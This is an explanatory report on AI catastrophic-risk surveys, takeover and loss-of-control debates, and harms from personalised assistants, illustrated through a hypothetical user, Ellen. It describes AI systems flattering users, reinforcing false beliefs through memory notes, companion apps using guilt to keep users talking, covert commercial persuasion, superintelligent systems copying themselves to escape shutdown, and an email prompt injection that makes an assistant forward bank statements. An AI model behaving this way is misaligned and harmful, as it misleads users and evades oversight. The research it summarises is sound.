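The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, dates from October 2023 and appeared in a journal two years later. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was about 5 per cent, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with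 Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post to which Grace replied. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind such numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts.

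The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool and tended to think that people could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters overlap. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both.

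Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The reading experiment is also some evidence against Field's explanation. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds, not even a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A short extract may not teach people much, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the scepticism, one would expect it to have some effect.

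Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is far higher than the LEAP figures. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the median LEAP expert gave 5 per cent by 2050 to an event that would leave most people alive. Hubinger gave at least twice that to the death of everyone, in less than half the time. His post contains no calculation. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considers current risks low, so his estimate is about future systems. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable".

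### How much the numbers are worth

All these estimates depend heavily on who is asked. People who expect catastrophe are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and the safety researchers in Field's sample disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that the risks were overstated. A 2022 forecasting tournament found a similar split. The median specialist gave human extinction from any cause a 6 per cent chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute behind LEAP, recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried people to work out why they disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

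The results may also depend on who chose to reply. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to. Grace and colleagues checked for this in their much larger sample and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Their survey has still drawn criticism, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underestimated how robust the method was because of misunderstandings.

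The wording and form of a question can change survey answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those asked to name a probability for a given year implied 34 years. Small percentages for extinction deserve little trust if such changes can move a date by decades.

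There is also no track record, because nobody can score forecasts of extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and at least one now looks too cautious. In LEAP's 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

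The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the numbers. In his view, the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as uniquely brilliant, and journalists assume that whoever builds the technology must know best. This is a fair complaint about how the press handled Hubinger's figure. Building language models gives a person some insight into whether future models will be hard to control, but not much into how governments or armies would react if one escaped human control. Even so, the complaint does not make the risk small, and much of the evidence comes from outside the companies, including from superforecasters with no professional stake in AI.

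The evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe is weak, but that is no reason to think the probability is zero. If a sceptic grants Carlsmith's first two steps and gives each of the other four only a 20 per cent chance, the result is 0.16 per cent, or about 1 in 600. To get close to zero, the sceptic has to be almost sure that a particular step fails, and nobody has shown which step that would be. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain has a harder task, because they need to be confident about every step. The evidence is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities between those extremes, so we can't tell from it whether Hubinger or the median LEAP expert is closer to the truth.

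### Would people have several chances to stop it?

Many critics accept that a dangerous AI is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have strong reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. They argued that we would see that coming and have many chances to change course. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, though he mainly meant misuse.

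Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these chances would come too late, because a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, break into networks, persuade people to help, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as being better than people at nearly everything. It is much weaker for a system that is brilliant at software but still needs people to repair its power supply. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

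Stopping before such a system is built offers a better chance, but it is difficult in practice. Developers would have to recognise the danger in time, though new abilities often appear unexpectedly, and competitors would have to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Swoboda and colleagues that a frightening incident could lead to restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and the world has largely avoided human cloning. But he worries that safer methods may cost more or produce weaker systems, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones.

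Governments have since shown that they can act. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the median LEAP expert gives even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2030. But people may not notice a problem in time. That summer, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after the victim had announced it. Chances to intervene are a good reason to put the risk well below certainty, and Carlsmith had already allowed for them when he gave his later steps probabilities of 65 and 40 per cent.

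### Are people the real danger?

A different objection, and a strong one, is that reckless or malicious people will do serious harm with AI long before any system acts on its own. Researchers have shown that an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any already known. Language models could also explain dangerous biology to people who lack the training.

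The LEAP panel also expects smaller disasters first. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often named critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Misuse is the more immediate risk, but that does not make loss of control less likely. If anything, the two risks rise together, because a model that can break into a power grid for a criminal also has the skill to do so without one. However, some of the catastrophic risk that experts foresee in surveys comes from people misusing AI, so the risk from loss of control must be smaller than the total.

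Swoboda and colleagues also examine the broader claim that the problem to fix is human failings. On this view, designers overlook consequences, users trust machines too much, and regulators act too late. If every AI disaster requires such a failure, fixing the failures would prevent the disasters, and nobody would need to study machine takeovers. The claim has some merit, since human mistakes made each of the 2026 incidents possible.

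The claim that human failings are to blame means little if it covers every accident. Several teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their work. A defender can call the lack of coordination a human failing, but by that standard every accident with any technology is one, and nobody can act on the advice to fix them. To make that advice specific, someone has to work out which failings would let a capable system escape, which means studying the extreme scenarios after all. Some failings may also be impossible to fix. People are slow, easily bored and bad at watching machines that usually work, and with a superintelligent system they might not get a second try.

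### How would it kill everyone?

Marcus accepts more of the argument than most sceptics do. He presumes that superintelligence will exist eventually, but doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will soon. He wrote in September 2026 that a motive and great intelligence would not be enough to kill every human being, and that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of the remaining steps. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, though he found its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. He also thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work.

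The usual reply is that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger opponent, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and people have seen beginners lose to grandmasters many times. Killing eight billion people scattered over every continent is a physical task, and intelligence does not remove physical obstacles by itself. Carlsmith lists some advantages misaligned systems might have in a conflict. They could copy themselves, a biological weapon would not harm them, and they might have no home territory to retaliate against. He also points out that the world's infrastructure is built around human needs. These points fall some way short of the detailed account Marcus asks for.

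Marcus's objection is a good reason to discount Hubinger's figure, which is about the death of all humans, but it is a weaker reason to discount Carlsmith's, which is about humanity permanently losing power. That could happen without most people dying. Marcus also does not think that AI is safe. Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus warned in October that AI would lead to deaths and that letting the industry police itself was not enough.

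## How do personalised assistants harm the people who use them?

An assistant can harm the person using it while remaining under human control. Most experiments isolate one cause of harm, such as flattery or advertising, but someone who uses an assistant every day may encounter several at once.

A hypothetical user, Ellen, illustrates how these harms could combine. She cancelled a holiday with her oldest friend, Ruth, the night before they were due to leave, and Ruth has stopped speaking to her. Over the next six weeks, Ellen discusses this and much else with an assistant that keeps notes on her. Researchers have mostly tested the stages of her story separately, so the links between them are inferred, even where the evidence for a single stage is good.

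### Sycophancy

In the first week, Ellen asks whether she was wrong to cancel. The assistant answers that she had every right to put herself first. It has only her side of the story, and its training favours answers like this one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard idealised version of that training, the probability of each possible answer changes like this:

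new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the rating that the second model predicts for the answer, and β is how strongly the training pushes towards high ratings. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time before training, and βr is one unit higher for every endorsement than for every correction. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, so the model then endorses the belief 54 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent if the gap is two units. If the model starts at 1 per cent, a one-unit gap raises the rate much less, to just under 3 per cent.

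Training of this kind amplifies a bias that comes from raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues found that this bias was common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing its result as little as possible.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Automated tests had looked good and trial users had liked it,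 so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, as The Decoder reports.

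The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour the model endorsed rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read one reply about an imagined dilemma. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of people who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

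Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the model. This is the paper's evidence for the "dependence" in its title, and it is fairly thin because it records what people said they would do after a single conversation. The sycophantic model was also compared with one that disapproved, since participants often took neutral answers as approval, so the experiments can't show how people would have behaved if they had consulted nobody.

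In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI while others consulted nobody, and then they all decided. The AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet the chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chat to drive people further apart. Making the AI even more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not reverse it.

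Conlon and Schwardmann think that the AI gave people useful information along with the flattery, and that regular users had learned to discount the flattery. Their tasks were rather different from a quarrel between friends. A model may have a lot of information about investing, but its only information about Ruth is what Ellen has typed, so it has few facts to offset its flattery. The results of Cheng and colleagues are therefore the better guide to Ellen's case, though those of Conlon and Schwardmann are a good reason not to assume that sycophancy spoils advice in general.

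None of this requires personalisation. A chatbot with no record of Ellen could have given her the same answer, and its influence might have faded as she forgot the conversation.

### Memory

Ellen's assistant saves a note that Ruth does not respect Ellen's boundaries, based on something similar Ellen said once in anger. In the second week, Ruth writes to suggest a coffee, and Ellen asks for help with a reply. Because the model has read the note, its draft is cool and guarded.

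Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether background about a user makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from these conversations. A short profile of the user, like those that memory features produce, increased agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or the newer GPT 5.1. Llama became 25 per cent more agreeable when given the user's full conversations, but also 15 per cent more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. In some models, part of the effect therefore comes simply from being given more text.

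An assistant can be more likely to adopt a user's mistake when it has a summary of a past conversation than when it has the full transcript. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They later asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often the model abandoned an originally correct answer for the user's wrong one. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

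| What the model could read | Switched to the user's wrong answer: science and medicine | Switched to the user's wrong answer: moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The main cause seems to be that the notes keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, whether the assistant had challenged the user in the original conversation made almost no difference to the moral questions. The user admitting the mistake helped far more, cutting the rate from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. Notes can also improve answers, since a fair description of Ruth would have influenced later replies just as the unfair one did. When the simulated user had been right, the notes led the models to correct between 72 and 87 per cent of their wrong answers to the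 moral questions.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that decide what to save without being asked. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right and asked for a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. In a new session, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent still told the client to use it to catalogue every item.

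Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of the runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6 per cent of the others. The notes probably cause much of this reliance, because when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs without a note. The difference in rates does not prove this on its own, because some claims may be both more likely to be saved and harder to ignore. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had, as happened with Ellen's angry remark.

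Newer models do much better on this test. GPT-5.5 failed in 53 or 71 per cent of cases, depending on the agent software around it, while GPT-6-Sol failed in 13 or 15 per cent. In 2025 OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments make a broad effect more likely, though its size depends on the model and on how the software takes notes.

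Personalisation can make a model more or less compliant, depending on the role it is playing. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of a user's age, employment, personality and other traits. The descriptions generally made the models more sympathetic and more hesitant. They also made models giving personal advice more likely to question how the user had framed the problem, but made models acting as a social peer in a debate more open to the user's position. In a test of one model over ten rounds of argument, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent drew on personal experience. When models judged who was to blame for a quarrel, the descriptions changed the tone of their judgements but not the substance.

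These results differ from those of Jain and colleagues, probably because the models were given different information about the user. A list of traits gives an adviser something to reason about, whereas two weeks of a person's messages may also contain opinions that the person would like to hear confirmed. The finding about roles also matters for Ellen, whose assistant began as an adviser. The more she treats it as a friend, the closer it comes to the role in which personalisation weakened the models' independence.

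### Attachment

By the fourth week Ellen talks to the assistant most evenings. Her sister would listen too, but Ellen would have to explain everything from the beginning, and her sister might take Ruth's side.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group used no AI. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, so this is evidence of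 a small change in how people felt rather than of isolation.

A separate experiment by the same team suggests how the change might begin. People who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the matter again.

The researchers wiped the chat history after every session, so none of these effects depended on the assistant remembering earlier sessions. An assistant that remembers might have a stronger effect, because Ellen would never have to explain herself twice, but the study did not test that.

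Developers of companion chatbots set out to encourage attachment. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe 18 traits of companions that could make attachment harmful. They acknowledge that they mostly offer hypotheses for others to test.

One of these traits is that the relationship has no natural end. Friends move away or lose interest, but an AI companion can persist indefinitely, so the user has to decide to leave. Users of the companion app Replika have reported feeling guilty about deleting their companion or leaving the account idle. One wrote that they had realised the companion's existence relied on their conversations, and had been unable to talk to it since. Such posts are good evidence that some people feel this way, but it is still a hypothesis that the lack of an endpoint reduces people's autonomy or damages their relationships with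 other people.

A company can also withdraw a companion or change its character. In 2025, OpenAI took only about 24 hours to restore the older GPT-4o, which in that case was an improvement. Knox and colleagues propose investigating whether withdrawing or changing a companion harms users who are attached to it. They propose similar research on companions that seem anxious about losing their user and companions that make the user feel protective.

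Better design might make it easier for people to part with an assistant. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset the children. But some that were raised well found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a positive ending like this might help.

Ellen's history with her assistant exists in one company's product, so she cannot easily take the relationship elsewhere. People have less to lose with an ordinary chatbot that starts afresh each time.

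### Influence on behalf of others

In the fifth week Ellen is sleeping badly and asks what might help. The assistant recommends an app with a monthly subscription. She can't tell whether it is the best one or whether its maker has paid for the recommendation.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book using a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote as sponsored. When the search page listed these near the top, readers chose one 22.4 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Placing them first among a chatbot's suggestions made little difference. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2 per cent.

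A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label did not help much. With both, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and the drop was small enough to be chance. Fewer people, 40.7 per cent, chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, but fewer than 15 per cent of that chatbot's users noticed any bias. The stakes were low, since most participants gave up their free book for a dollar. Each person also used the chatbot for only one shopping task, so these figures measure its influence without a long history of the user.

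Political persuasion by a personalised assistant seems much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. They asked existing AI users to bring a document from their old assistant setting out their preferences. After four weeks of normal use, some of the assistants began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

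Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against people's views moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of votes and the hidden campaign about 1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

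The hidden campaign rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its targets had encountered any mention of it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 per cent of people never encountered one. This is more reassuring about political campaigns than about advertising, because people who ask what to buy create the opportunity themselves, as Ellen did when she raised the subject of sleep.

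It is also unclear how much knowing the user makes an assistant's arguments themselves more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises research showing that messages that fit someone's personality can work better than generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic facts about the other person. But other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic message. A personalised assistant may benefit more from timing, since its notes can reveal when someone is tired, lonely or about to spend money. The experiments with ebooks and basic income did not test the effect of timing.

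The company that runs an assistant may also want to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which lets the software respond before they go. In an audit of such apps, nearly half the replies to a farewell used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure. These replies seem to hold people's attention by making them curious or angry. They made people curious even after very little previous contact, so personalisation may not add much to this effect. Flourish, an app designed around wellbeing, showed no sign of the practice, so companies can evidently avoid it.

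Competition for users won't necessarily make assistants more and more flattering. People may want some flattery, but no more than they already get. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an extra-sycophantic version of a model less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy.

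### Access to mail, files and accounts

In the sixth week Ellen connects her mailbox so the assistant can claim the cost of the cancelled holiday from her insurer. The claim needs three emails, but the mailbox also holds letters from her doctor, bank statements and fifteen years of messages from Ruth.

Personalised assistants can bring up private details where they don't belong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions that they could answer without knowing anything about the user. Some versions of the questions came with a user profile, which included income and physical and mental health, or with records of earlier conversations. The models often worked such details into their answers anyway. Personal context worsened their scores for irrelevant personalisation by 45.9 per cent on average, and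 made them more likely to leave out options useful to the user.

A misplaced personal detail does little damage if only the user reads it. But if a user asks for a letter to her employer, the assistant might mention her insomnia in the draft, and she might send it without noticing. A chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations could make this mistake only if she had mentioned her insomnia in the same conversation.

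Assistants can also infer things from a user's messages. In a study by Jain and colleagues, 71 per cent of participants said GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their political views at least somewhat accurately from two weeks of queries, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4. A full mailbox would give a model far more information. Velez and colleagues' transfer documents also show how easily a description of someone can move from one company's assistant to another's, and a thief could use such a document just as easily.

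Outsiders can attack the assistant itself. A language model processes its instructions and the emails it is given as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to follow. A stranger could send Ellen an email telling the assistant to forward her latest bank statement, and an assistant that can both read and send mail might do so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The same attack can work on an ordinary chatbot if Ellen pastes the email into it, but that chatbot cannot search her mailbox or send anything from her account. The risk follows from how the software works, but we cannot infer from this alone how often such attacks succeed.

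Access to the mailbox can affect Ellen even if nothing leaks. Her assistant's notes already describe Ruth as someone who ignores boundaries. If Ellen asks again whether she was right to cancel, the assistant can search fifteen years of messages and will probably find a few that fit that description. Ellen then has less reason to doubt the answer than in the first week, when the assistant had only her account of Ruth and couldn't quote Ruth herself. But a search for Ruth's kindness would have found messages too.

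## How common and how serious is the harm from assistants?

Experiments can show that an assistant is able to sway someone like Ellen, but not how many people assistants have harmed. Finding that out requires searching millions of private conversations, which only the companies that run the assistants can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried. Each would look better if it found little harm, which is a reason to be wary of low figures, though neither company's results are especially flattering.

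### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. An estimated 0.15 per cent, including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot.

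ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The percentages come to 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each with signs of suicidal planning and signs of strong attachment. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026). At the same rates, the totals would now be 840,000 for the first group and 1.8 million for each of the other two. But the rates may well have changed, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift considerably as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

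The figures don't show that the chatbot is the cause, though the headline of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* makes it sound that way. Someone who is already suicidal may tell a chatbot about it, and the conversation may leave them better off, worse off or no different. Any product this popular will have many suicidal users. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's weekly users make up about 15 per cent of the world's population, so at the average rate, roughly 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

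Some of the 1.2 million were probably not suicidal either. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so this example uses invented ones. If 10 users in every 10,000 are planning suicide, and the system catches nine of them but wrongly flags six of the others, it flags 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 per cent, and 40 per cent of those flags are wrong.

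OpenAI also did not publish how often ChatGPT answered people in crisis badly, which would be the best measure of harm. It estimated that recent changes had cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide by 65 per cent, but did not give the rate before or after. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. That number seems to come from a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, in which 91 per cent of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards. The company says that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. It is also hard to say what counts as a bad answer, since clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

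### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Most people whom an assistant misleads are not in a crisis of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader sort of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, and a larger model graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion.

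| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that the distortion happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant to say what is right | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to the assistant | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

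Few conversations have severe potential for harm. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative number, would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The rate also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1 per cent, which lowered the average because software made up about 40 per cent of all the conversations. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to talk about their personal life therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate. The risk was also higher among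 users who were in distress, attached to the assistant or inclined to treat it as an authority.

The assistant rarely made up false information. More often it agreed too strongly with something the user already believed, most commonly about what another person was thinking, as Ellen's assistant did about Ruth. Users came back for more confirmation and built on the assistant's answers, so these conversations tended to escalate.

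The last column of the table comes closest to measuring harm. The researchers counted a distortion as having happened if, for instance, the user acted on a false belief or regretted following the assistant's advice. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. Others sent messages the assistant had written and then felt the words were not their own. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot. The rates could also overstate serious harm, since the actions people took on false beliefs included cancelling subscriptions and writing documents.

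The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models in May, but the increase continued over several months, so the release can't explain all of it. A shift towards personal subjects can't either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase may also reflect a change in who left ratings. As models made fewer simple mistakes, users had fewer to complain about, and personal conversations may have become a larger share of those rated.

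Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic answers. Ratings fell well below average when the conversation showed, often through expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their own values. They stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false. A company that relies on ratings would therefore get little warning of mistakes users never notice.

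Anthropic's training appears to offset some of this. The researchers used one of the company's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the rate of such replies changed little.

The study has several weaknesses. It covers only Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or a companion app. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person like Ellen over six weeks. The grading is also rough. The model came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so it could call a severe case moderate and still count as agreeing. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not precise measurements.

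### Does using a chatbot make people worse off?

Neither company compared its users with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Without that comparison, an unhappy group of users could mean that chatbots make people unhappy or that unhappy people choose to use chatbots. Researchers call the second possibility self-selection and can rule it out by deciding at random who uses the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Using the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships.

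People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and those who most wanted company tended to see it that way. But the researchers measured the size of the effect regardless of its direction, so someone who said Replika had greatly improved their friendships would score as high as someone who said it had ruined them. The link is also a correlation within the group that used the chatbot, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to find Replika humanlike.

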